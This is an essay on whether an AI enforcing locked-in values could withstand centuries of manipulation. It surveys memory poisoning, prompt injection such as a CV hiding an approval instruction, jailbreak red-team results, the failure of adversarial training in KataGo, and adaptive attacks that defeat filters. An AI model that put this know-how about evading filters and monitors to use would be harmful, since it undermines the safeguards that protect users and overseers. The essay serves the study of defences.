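# Could an AI's values withstand centuries of attempts to manipulate it?

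## What would an AI have to resist to keep its values for centuries?

Lock-in is a state in which an important feature of the future, such as which values hold power, is very unlikely to change. No regime has achieved it so far. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. Leaders die and their successors see things differently, foreign armies invade, new technologies favour new customs, and soldiers or officials stop obeying. Some writers argue that advanced AI would remove most of these causes of change at once, because software does not age, can be copied exactly, and could do the work of the soldiers, police and administrators every regime has depended on.

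### The claim

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) make the argument most fully in *AGI and Lock-in*. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that people could then store a detailed specification of almost any set of values without losing information and, with enough investment, build institutions staffed by AGI that pursue those values faithfully. If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for millions of years, perhaps trillions. They focus on whether this is feasible and discuss only briefly whether anyone would want to do it.

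"AGI and Lock-In" presents its arguments about storing values and defending a dominant institution as solid. It expresses less certainty that AI systems would keep the same goals while they work and learn in the world. It identifies no credible objection to total stability, but it also offers no argument that rules out every source of change. It presents millions of years on Earth as the easy case, since an institution could last that long by stagnating, giving up growth and new technology so that it seldom meets a situation its founders did not foresee. Within a few centuries, an AI would not face the distant obstacles the paper raises, such as alien civilisations and the death of the Sun, but it would face hostile people from the first day.

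The philosopher William MacAskill gives a more concrete version in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. He imagines a hegemon, which might be a country, a company, an alliance or a world government, that wants to preserve a constitution indefinitely. The hegemon builds an AGI that understands the constitution and aims to enforce it. It then either lets the AGI run the country or designs every military and police AI to obey the constitution and consult the AGI when a case is unclear. It keeps copies of the AGI in several places. Because the AIs that do the daily work will learn and change, the hegemon reloads the original from time to time to check that they still hold to their task. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means, instead of having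 to ask the Supreme Court.

An enforcer is an AI system like this one, or a group of them, with the task and the power to keep a set of values or rules in force. It does not strictly need a single dominant power behind it. Two rival countries could have AIs enforce a treaty, provided each could verify that the other's military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse add in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that such an agreement could remain in force after both countries had stopped wanting it. An enforcer also would not have to be perfect at the start. MacAskill describes a government that is secure for ten years, uses that time to make itself secure for another twenty, and then uses those twenty years to gain forty more.

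What an enforcer must withstand depends on the definition of lock-in. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) defines it as a state in which key aspects of civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues object that this depends on whose abilities count, which gets confusing when the beings in charge could change things but prefer not to. They define lock-in as a drop in uncertainty, after which far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability than before. Under their definition, an enforcer that is able to act against its constitution can still maintain lock-in, if it is unlikely enough that anyone ever gets it to do so.

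### Where manipulation gets in

The argument about storage is strong. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of every bit and goes by the majority, and each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping before the next check. The majority is then wrong about three times in a million. With five copies, it is wrong about once in a hundred million. The error rate falls exponentially as copies are added, while the hardware cost grows linearly, and Finnveden and colleagues note that the same method works for computation. But the errors have to be independent, and a meteor that hits the computer would destroy all five copies together.

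They name a second limit, which matters more for an enforcer. Error correction guarantees that a machine stores its data and runs its program correctly, but it doesn't protect against changes that arise from processing data correctly. For example, a lie in a diplomatic cable could still change a machine whose hardware works flawlessly.

The behavior of today's language models depends on their weights and their context. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they normally stay fixed while the model is in use. The context is the text the model is working from, such as the developer's instructions, the conversation, and any document or web page it has opened. Someone who can only send the model messages can change its context but not its weights. If operators close the session and load the same weights with an empty context, the model returns to its starting state. Human institutions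 have nothing like this reset, because they can't return a guard to the state he was in before a smuggler persuaded him.

So a manipulated model will often commit only a lapse, a single action against its values that ends when its operators reset that running copy. But an AI working as an enforcer would run into all the exceptions.

An AI would have to resist malicious instructions planted in its memory. Because a context can hold only so much text, developers give long-running models a separate store of notes, which the model reads at the start of each session. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) describe an email with a planted instruction that misrepresents the user's wishes and asks for invoices to go to a stranger's address. A model without memory might leak one invoice, but a model with memory might file the instruction as a user preference and leak every invoice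 from then on. To measure the effect, they ran 155 sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, planted one malicious passage in each, and watched the sessions that followed. All five memory systems they tested were susceptible, though to very different degrees. In the experiments in *Hidden in Memory* (2026), assistants including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini stored made-up memories about a user, which could influence their behaviour after the original malicious text was gone.

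An enforcer could avoid this by remembering nothing, but it is hard to see how it would then govern, since it has to follow precedents and keep track of treaties. Learning creates a similar problem. If an enforcer improves with experience by updating its weights, as MacAskill expects the AIs under the constitutional AGI to do, then outsiders can influence its weights through what they show it. Resetting it to an older version would remove the useful learning as well as the damage. Finnveden and colleagues accept that systems can't all be constantly reset and still act competently, so they propose that less exposed copies supervise the experienced ones.

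### Behaviour, beliefs and values

Manipulation is any attempt, through an AI's inputs, to make it act against its values. It can change the AI's behaviour, its beliefs or the values themselves. Suppose an AI enforces a ban on nerve gas. Someone might word a request so that the AI approves a shipment it would normally have stopped. This affects only that conversation, and a fresh session fixes it. Someone else might convince the AI that the nerve-gas plant makes pesticide. Its values are intact, but it will keep approving shipments until it gets accurate information. If it comes to see nerve gas as acceptable, its values have changed, and correcting the facts won't change them back. The AI then has to be restored from a stored copy.

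With current models these layers are hard to tell apart from outside, since "belief" and "value" are shorthand for patterns in what a model writes and does. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, had pairs of models debate moral dilemmas and borderline safety requests, and compared their positions before and after. After ten rounds, the stated positions of GPT-5, then a leading OpenAI model, had shifted by 54.7%. Its actions, judged by which tool it chose for a related task, had shifted by 40.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 shifted more in its actions (40.0%) than in its stated positions (24.9%). An enforcer's overseers therefore could not rely on asking it whether it still agreed with the constitution.

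The safety requests were contested cases that one model in the pair had accepted and the other had refused, so the figures are weak evidence about commitments a model holds firmly. The shifts also came from text in the context and did not change the weights, so a new session would start from the old position.

### Four routes

Attackers have four broad routes to any of these changes.

Trickery gets a system to act without giving it any reason that bears on its values. It includes jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse, and prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads as if they came from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate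 hides an instruction in a CV to approve it, and the model does. A language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from information. Databases had a similar problem, SQL injection, which engineers solved by keeping commands and data apart. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever solve prompt injection in the same way.

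An attacker can also use argument, offering reasons openly, and none of them has to be false. A province that resents surveillance might argue that the constitution's commitment to liberty forbids the monitoring the enforcer uses to uphold the constitution. The enforcer cannot just refuse to listen, because applying old rules to new circumstances is a large part of its job. Finnveden and colleagues say that whether a change counts as drift or as a proper response to new information depends on the original goal. A constitution that is meant to change through voting or moral reflection has to let argument change it to some extent.

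False evidence can lead the enforcer to a wrong conclusion even when its reasoning is sound. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an AI agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds and hears from a customer that a refund never arrived. If it did arrive, the worker can follow every rule and still pay twice. Resetting the enforcer clears a deceptive conversation but does little about forged records, because a fresh copy that consults them will reach the same wrong conclusion.

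That comparison also includes a plain threat, since the customer promises harm unless the refund comes through. Unlike the other routes, threats and bribes may not require the attacker to confuse or deceive anyone. The threat can be real, and an enforcer with sound values and accurate beliefs might still conclude that granting one exemption does less harm than letting a city be destroyed. A bribe works the same way but promises a benefit instead of harm, as when a state offers to adopt the constitution in return for a single exception.

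Real attacks combine these routes. OpenAI reports that the most effective prompt injections increasingly resemble social engineering, in which con artists exploit people's trust. It also reports that filters usually miss fully developed attacks of this kind, because detecting them amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

All four routes work through what the enforcer reads. Editing the stored weights, retraining the model or seizing the machines are different kinds of attack, and they call for different defences, such as locks, guards, encryption and spare copies on other continents. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution could handle most of these attacks, though cybersecurity is their main doubt. Manipulation could still help an attacker here, because the easiest way to reach the stored weights may be to fool the system that guards them.

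### From a lapse to a lasting break

A lasting break is a failure that the enforcer does not undo, so the values stop being enforced. Most lapses would fall well short of that. Whether a lapse becomes a lasting break depends on how much authority the manipulated copy had, how many copies failed together, and whether anyone could reverse what they did.

The damage a manipulated model could do depends on its authority. When a model can use tools, David C puts the possible damage at the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. The customer-service worker is safe to employ because the company caps refunds. An enforcer is harder to limit. MacAskill's version commands the army and the police, and a cap tight enough to make it harmless might also leave it unable to enforce anything.

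Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI systems in a dominant institution would make occasional mistakes, but that a serious attempt to bring the institution down would probably take a long sequence of visibly dangerous actions and have a high chance of being discovered. This argument is persuasive for isolated mistakes but weaker if an attacker can send one successful message to thousands of copies with identical weights, because they could all fail at once.

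A lapse can cause irreversible harm without permanently compromising the AI's values. If a tricked enforcer lets a terrorist release a pathogen, the deaths are permanent, but the enforcer may be in full control the next morning. Lapses threaten the values themselves when they damage the means of recovery, such as by overwriting the reference copy, tolerating the growth of a rival army, or handing command to people who will not give it back.

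The AI would also have to resist pressure to approve a successor that doesn't share its values. An enforcer that lasts for centuries may well have to be replaced by better models. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how the United States could credibly limit what its AI systems will do, discusses a chain of guarantees in which each system helps to build the next only if the next will carry the same guarantee. The paper argues that steering behaviour is already difficult, and that making it persist across many generations would presumably be harder. A single lapse at a handover could pass to every later generation.

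Meeting one of these conditions can make up for not meeting another. An attacker who manipulates a single copy with sole authority over the reference weights could cause a lasting change in the AI's values through one act, but if a hundred copies must agree to any change, the attacker has to manipulate all of them.

Security engineers already divide the problem in two. David C concludes that the best anyone can hope for with prompt injection is to reduce the likelihood of attacks or their impact, and OpenAI wants systems that limit the damage even when some attacks succeed. For an enforcer, the corresponding questions are how often determined attackers can cause a lapse, and whether the rest of the system can contain each lapse before it becomes permanent. Neither prevention nor containment has to be perfect, but the weaker one is, the more the enforcer depends on the other. An enforcer that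 lapsed once a day would lapse about 110,000 times in three hundred years, and its values would survive only if it recovered every time.

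## How easily are today's models tricked?

Nobody has yet built an enforcer, so nobody has measured how often determined people could make one lapse. The closest evidence comes from misuse safeguards, the measures AI companies take to stop their models from helping with bioweapons, cyberattacks and similar harms. Companies and governments pay testers called red teamers to act as attackers and try to get round these safeguards. Red teamers mainly look for a universal jailbreak, a trick that works on most of the harmful requests in a category. Without one, an attacker needs a new trick for nearly every question.

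### From minutes to hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that works with the leading AI companies, described two years of its testing in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). Its red teamers found a universal jailbreak for every system they attacked. The jailbroken models gave out prohibited information about as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

The defences had still improved. Using an already public weakness, an expert needed ten minutes to get one model to answer most requests about biological misuse. On a model released six months later, this took more than seven hours, roughly forty times as long, and required a new jailbreak. The Institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

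That comparison involves only two models, in one of the areas that companies defend most heavily. Davies (2025) gave more comparisons in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's testing. His team took about five hours to break one model on biological requests, but about ten minutes to break it on other kinds of harmful request. Some recent models took half an hour and others five hours. Davies thinks this unevenness makes the field hard to follow from outside. A company can truthfully report that its new model is very robust, and soon afterwards a stranger can post a shocking answer from it. This can happen because the company hardened the model only against a narrow set of requests.

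There is little sign so far that models get much better at seeing through tricks as they become more capable. Davies recalls that some people once expected them to, and people hoping for an incorruptible enforcer might expect the same of a much more intelligent AI. The Institute and the security company Gray Swan AI ran a public competition in which people attacked many models. The Institute then compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Differences in GPQA scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). More capable models did slightly better on average, but Davies attributes the large gains to companies' targeted investment in defence.

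This result doesn't settle what would happen with a far more intelligent system. Companies differ enormously in how much they spend on safeguards, which could hide a real effect of capability. Davies calls GPQA a flawed benchmark, and the comparison covers only models up to 2025. But greater capability can also help attackers, because a strong model may understand messages that the weaker model monitoring it can't read.

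Davies ended his talk by saying that attackers had become more sophisticated every time defenders made progress, and that the field was far from solving the problem against dedicated adversaries. Adam Gleave, who runs the research nonprofit FAR.AI and has worked on such attacks for a decade, was also pessimistic about defence until recently, according to the introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's interview with him, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* FAR.AI's own tests in July 2026 gave some reason for both pessimism and optimism.

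### When a search finds nothing

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, ran those tests on four leading models. They collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and built tools to combine them into complete attacks, with more than 100 million possible combinations. They tried 1,000 random combinations on each model, and another 500 put together with expert guidance. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. They also estimated the average cost to an attacker of finding a universal jailbreak by random search.

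| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000, if one exists |

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 on cyber requests alone at $24. Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests on the previous version, Grok 4.3, and none on Grok 4.5. But in the other four areas, the newer model was about as weak as the old one or weaker. Companies can fix one weakness without making a model harder to fool in general, which is worrying for an enforcer that has to pass its values on to many successors.

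All 1,500 attacks on each of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed, but that doesn't show the models are safe. Suppose the 1,000 random attacks were a fair sample of the 100 million possible ones, and that three in every thousand possible attacks work. All 1,000 would still fail about one time in twenty. The random search therefore can't confidently rule out a few hundred thousand working attacks among the untested combinations, which is why Timm and colleagues give only a lower bound on the cost for these two models.

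They also left out attacks that adapt to the target's answers, which they describe as powerful but often more complex and expensive. Anyone seriously trying to corrupt an enforcer would use such attacks.

The UK Institute's red teamers did adapt, and they broke GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated four days before FAR.AI's testing week began, reports that the Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round, often within hours. Some of them worked throughout long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them, and the model seemed to keep its full ability. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each jailbreak the Institute reported, so FAR.AI attacked a model with those fixes in place. The Institute still expects further testing to turn up similar jailbreaks.

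FAR.AI's search also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, the previous OpenAI model. But the Institute's experts found one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The two teams may have tested different versions of the safeguards, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. Still, an outsider who knew only FAR.AI's result would have trusted the model too much.

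The Institute's testers had advantages that ordinary attackers lack. OpenAI let them read the reasoning of the model's safety monitor and the exact wording of its policy, and showed them in real time how the filters labelled each message. This made the test harsher than what a public chatbot faces, but it may be closer to what an enforcer would face. The enforcer's constitution would have to be public for people to obey it, and attackers could learn a good deal about how the enforcer interprets it by watching its decisions for decades.

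### What happened to Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with a restricted model called Mythos 5. Its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reported that outside testers in a bounty programme had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but that the UK Institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. According to SC World's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, the bounty hunters made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each of which worked only on a specific and fairly simple task.

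Shortly after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, but Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. On June 12, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. They had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

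Anthropic complied but objected. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks like this one would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Its later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

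Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) takes a harsher view than Anthropic, stressing that people got past the model's guardrails against cyberattacks almost at once. Anthropic has an obvious interest in playing the episode down, although US government researchers who tested the safeguards agreed that they were very strong. Anthropic's comparison with other models is good evidence that the attackers gained little, but thousands of hours of testing before the launch had not prevented a bypass that outsiders found within three days.

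Anthropic responded by training a new filter, a separate model that screens what goes into and comes out of Fable 5. The filter blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique that Amazon reported, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had already been blocking many requests that were probably innocent to leave what it calls a safety margin, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the filter reaches only material that is unlikely to do harm. It had made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and it regards the jailbreaks reported by the end of June as intrusions into the margin.

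When a commercial model goes offline, as Fable 5 did for nineteen days, its customers will use something else. If an AI enforcer went offline for that long, its rules would go unenforced unless an older version could take over.

### Rating a jailbreak

The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about how serious the jailbreak was, and the industry had no agreed way to measure that. In July, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale that it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from 0, for findings that are merely informative, to 4, for critical ones. The score combines four things:

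- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have
- how many different offensive tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily an attacker could get hold of it

Reviewers can raise the score if they think it understates the risk, but they can't lower it. If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new, the score is zero whatever the other answers are. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. In its example, a jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell then, when no other tool could, would rate as serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak with the same result would score zero.

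One objection is that companies do the scoring themselves. Barton-Cooper, who has reported jailbreaks, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies evaluate such reports behind closed doors and have an incentive to downplay them. An enforcer's overseers would be in a similar position if they decided whether it had lapsed.

The scale would also measure the wrong thing for an enforcer. Comparing what an attacker gained from Fable 5 with what GPT-5.5 would have given them makes sense when the concern is how much more dangerous the attacker has become. But if someone tricks an enforcer into pardoning the leader of a coup, it matters whether the lapse could turn into a lasting break, not whether the method was old or a weaker AI would have fallen for it too.

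This difference also helps the enforcer. FAR.AI worries that attackers who fail with one company's model will move to another, so strong safeguards on Claude do little good if Grok will answer the same question for $58. But a person who wants an official pardon has to get it from a system that can grant one, so a well-defended enforcer depends only on the defences of the AIs that share its authority, not on those of every other AI.

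### What these attacks show about values

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes the same arrangement. When Fable 5's filters flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, so the main model's values don't affect the outcome. FAR.AI's failure to break Fable 5 is therefore much stronger evidence about the whole system than about how firmly the model itself would refuse.

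OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol offer a rare separate measure of the model's own resistance to jailbreaks and the protection added by the system around it. The company spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of tasks in which a model has to reproduce known software vulnerabilities. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for the model without the jailbreak. With blocking on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time, and it stopped working entirely after OpenAI strengthened its defences. Nearly all the protection came from the system around the model.

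An enforcer could have filters too, and its founders wouldn't care which component stopped an attack. But filters miss some attacks. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biological cases and 80.6% of the cyber cases. The model's own values would have to stop whatever the filters missed, and OpenAI's experiment suggests that these values can fail almost completely.

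A successful jailbreak doesn't always show that a model's values are weak, though. Cybersecurity is a particularly poor test of values, because defenders and criminals often ask for the same thing. Anthropic's list of high-risk activities includes breaking into systems, raising one's level of access and writing exploits, all of which security professionals do for clients. The professional differs from the criminal in who they are and whether they have permission, and the model usually can't check either. By Anthropic's account, the technique that led to the withdrawal of Fable 5 amounted to asking it to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. A model with excellent values might well help with that. In the terms of the earlier nerve-gas example, it would have a false belief about the user rather than bad values.

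An enforcer would face this problem too, but it could do more about it. OpenAI and Anthropic already give verified users access to abilities they withhold from the public. An enforcer could require any important request to include proof of identity and arrive through an official channel. Impostors would then have to defeat those checks as well as fool the AI.

The enforcer's largest advantage is that it could refuse far more often than a public chatbot can. Suppose a chatbot holds ten million conversations a day, a thousand of them malicious. A filter that interrupts 5% of conversations, which is about the upper limit Anthropic reports for Fable 5 at launch, would interrupt half a million a day, almost all of them innocent. The company would lose customers and face pressure to loosen the filter. Suppose instead that an enforcer receives two hundred requests a day for exemptions from a ban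 on nerve gas. It could review every one slowly and suspiciously, and wrongly turning down half of them would do little harm.

Some of the evidence supports this. The UK Institute suggests that misuse categories with fewer benign applications may be easier to defend, such as biological misuse, where its testers needed hours instead of minutes. But Fable 5 shows the commercial pressure to loosen safeguards. At launch, Anthropic sent most questions about biology and chemistry to the older model. Weeks later, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, it had rewritten the rules to let more harmless questions through. An enforcer would face less of this pressure, since the people it turned away couldn't switch to a competitor.

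But refusing is only safe when doing nothing is safe. A chatbot that wrongly declines a question wastes someone's time, but a police AI that wrongly declines to act on reports of a coup may let the constitution it guards be overthrown. Plotters could try to cause this by making genuine warnings look like attempts at manipulation. The more an enforcer has to do, the less it can rely on refusal. MacAskill's version would have to act on reports from millions of people that it can't fully verify, while an AI that only guarded a short list of prohibitions would be much closer to the favourable case.

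An enforcer would also attract more determined opponents than any of these testers. The UK Institute measured its attacks in hours, and FAR.AI's lower bound for its two strongest models was $14,000, a trivial sum for a government or a wealthy conspirator. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks, and aims instead to make the remaining ones so slow and expensive that it can detect attackers before they do large-scale harm. OpenAI can suspend the accounts of people who keep trying. That is a reasonable way to protect a product, but an enforcer couldn't shut out a rebellious province this way.

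All of these testers attacked products for the general public, which have to help strangers with almost any subject. A better test for an enforcer would give a model one narrow rule, let it refuse anything doubtful, and measure how long experts needed to get it to approve a single violation. It would also have to count the times the model should have acted and didn't.

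## Do adversarial training and filters give lasting resistance?

When someone finds a new way to trick a model, its developer usually trains the model or its filters to resist that trick, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. An enforcer's founders would want this process to end, because they hope to fix the values in place and then leave the system alone. Researchers have tried to end it for image classifiers, then Go programs, and now language models.

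### How adversarial training works

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model and train it on the attacks that succeed. Suppose they want a program to label road signs correctly even after someone has tampered with the pictures. They repeat four steps:

1. Take a picture and its correct label, such as "stop sign".
2. Search for the small change to the picture that makes the program most wrong. The developers limit the change, for example by allowing no pixel to move more than 8 steps on a scale of 255.
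3. Adjust the program's weights so that it labels the altered picture correctly.
4. Take the next picture and search again, because the new weights have new weak spots.

In symbols, the procedure tries to solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\ x+\delta,\ y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a picture from the training data $D$, $y$ is its correct label, $\theta$ is the program's weights, and $L$ measures how wrong the program is. The inner $\max$ searches the set $S$ of changes the attacker may make for the change $\delta$ that makes the program most wrong. The outer $\min$ searches for weights that keep the average error low when every picture has its worst change. For a language model, $x$ could be a request for help with nerve gas, $y$ a refusal, and $\delta$ whatever the attacker writes around the request.

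A model can do well on this objective and still be easy to fool. Training covers only the changes in $S$, so a model that resists small pixel changes may fail when someone rotates the sign. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large model, so developers train on the worst input their search finds, and a better search may find a worse one. The objective also averages over the training examples, but a real attacker will choose the example the model handles worst.

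As a shortcut, many developers train models on a fixed collection of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that this fails quickly once attackers adapt. According to the paper, only training that keeps searching for new attacks has produced meaningful resistance, and only to the kind of attack it searched for.

The history of image classifiers gives little reason to expect a final fix. Researchers showed in 2013 that tiny changes to a picture could make a classifier mislabel it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramer, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 defences recently published at leading conferences, although the designers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the particular defence. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues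 (2025) consider even small pixel changes a largely unsolved problem. They expect the problem to be harder for language models, because there is no natural limit on what an attacker can write and no simple test of whether an answer is harmful.

They also report a more hopeful view, that jailbreaks might be a simpler problem than misclassified images. An image classifier has to label every possible picture correctly, but a safe language model only has to avoid certain behaviour, whatever the context. This is another reason to limit an enforcer to a short list of prohibitions.

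### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

A robust AI should be easy to build for Go, because the best programs play far better than any human, the rules limit the moves available each turn, and the programs learn by playing against an opponent that is trying to win.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's neural network but couldn't see its weights. It first learned to get KataGo to end games too early, and won 99.9% of games this way when KataGo played without looking ahead. Learning this took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

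Wang and colleagues blocked the trick with a hard rule about when KataGo could end a game, then trained the adversary again. It learned to capture a large ring-shaped group of stones that KataGo misjudged as safe. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, yet it lost to amateurs. Human experts learned the ring attack and used it without computer help against several superhuman programs.

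KataGo's creator, David Wu, responded with adversarial training. Since December 2022, he has started about 0.1% of KataGo's practice games from positions where the ring attack is under way, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. KataGo learned to beat the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then attacked this version and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*.

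The original adversary never beat Wu's version. But after further training that used 8% as much computing as the defence had, it won 92% of games with a slight variant of the same attack. Another adversary won 91% of games against KataGo at a moderate search setting, using an unrelated trick that leads KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. Wu added both attacks to the training in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues still beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games, with KataGo examining 65,536 positions per move.

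Tseng and colleagues also spent nine rounds training an adversary against KataGo and then training KataGo against the adversary. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries most of the time. But the last adversary, after about a quarter as much training as KataGo, won 42% of games even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary, which had never trained against the intermediate versions, won 81% of games after training with less than 5% of the computing used to train KataGo, though it mostly failed when KataGo searched more deeply. The researchers also built a professional-level Go program on a different type of neural network, in case the old type caused the weakness. A retrained adversary beat it 78% of the time.

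Most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring. They differ only subtly to a human, and people can easily explain to a novice how to defend against all of them. KataGo seems to have learned to handle the rings it trained against without learning the general idea. An enforcer trained on ten thousand attempts to trick it into pardoning a coup leader might likewise fail on the next one.

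Some of the results are more encouraging. Defending against any one fixed attack took little computing, and the defences made new attacks harder to find. During the arms race, finding attacks took eighteen times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think a Go program might become fully robust if someone found a way to generate a wide variety of training attacks with much less computing.

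The attackers in these studies also had the advantage of practising against a copy of KataGo that never changed. Opponents of an enforcer with fixed weights would have the same advantage if they could steal a copy or test it often enough.

### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues applied the lesson from image classifiers to language models. They examined 12 published or commercial defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. Many of the original tests had used old attacks from public collections, or automated attacks not adapted to the defence.

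For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose an attack method that they expected to work and tuned it. Some methods used a second language model to propose attacks and refine the most successful ones. Others used the target model's internal calculations to design attacks. The researchers also held an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences. They published the study in 2026 at USENIX Security, a leading computer-security conference.

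| How the defence works | Defences | Success of adapted automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds or repeats instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | above 95% on each |
| Trains the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Screens text with a separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | above 90% on three, 71% on PIGuard |
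| Runs a hidden check on the model | Data Sentinel, MELON | above 80% on Data Sentinel, 76% on MELON |

The usual tests can greatly overstate a defense's resistance. Attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, but attacks adapted to it succeeded 96% of the time. MELON relied partly on attackers not knowing how it worked, and their success rate rose from 76% to 95% once they did. Such secrecy would give an enforcer little protection over decades, since the people who build and maintain the enforcer will retire, quarrel or defect.

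On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors collectively succeeded every time. The last section described a similar gap between FAR.AI's fixed library of techniques and the UK Institute's experts.

Nasr and colleagues showed that attacks exist, but they deliberately assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. They mostly tested the defences one at a time, and several were small filters or simple additions to the instructions. A company that combined much larger filters, monitoring and account bans might do a lot better.

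### Filters that lasted longer

Anthropic's filters are the best public example of that. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started with plain-language rules on what a model may and may not discuss. They call this list a constitution, though it covers far less than the constitution an enforcer would guard. A language model used the rules to write many harmless and harmful exchanges. The researchers translated and reworded these, added known jailbreak styles, and trained two filters on the results. One filter read the user's message, and the other read the model's answer as it appeared and could cut it off partway.

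Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for commercial use. A later version refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than an unprotected model and needed 23.7% more computing. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

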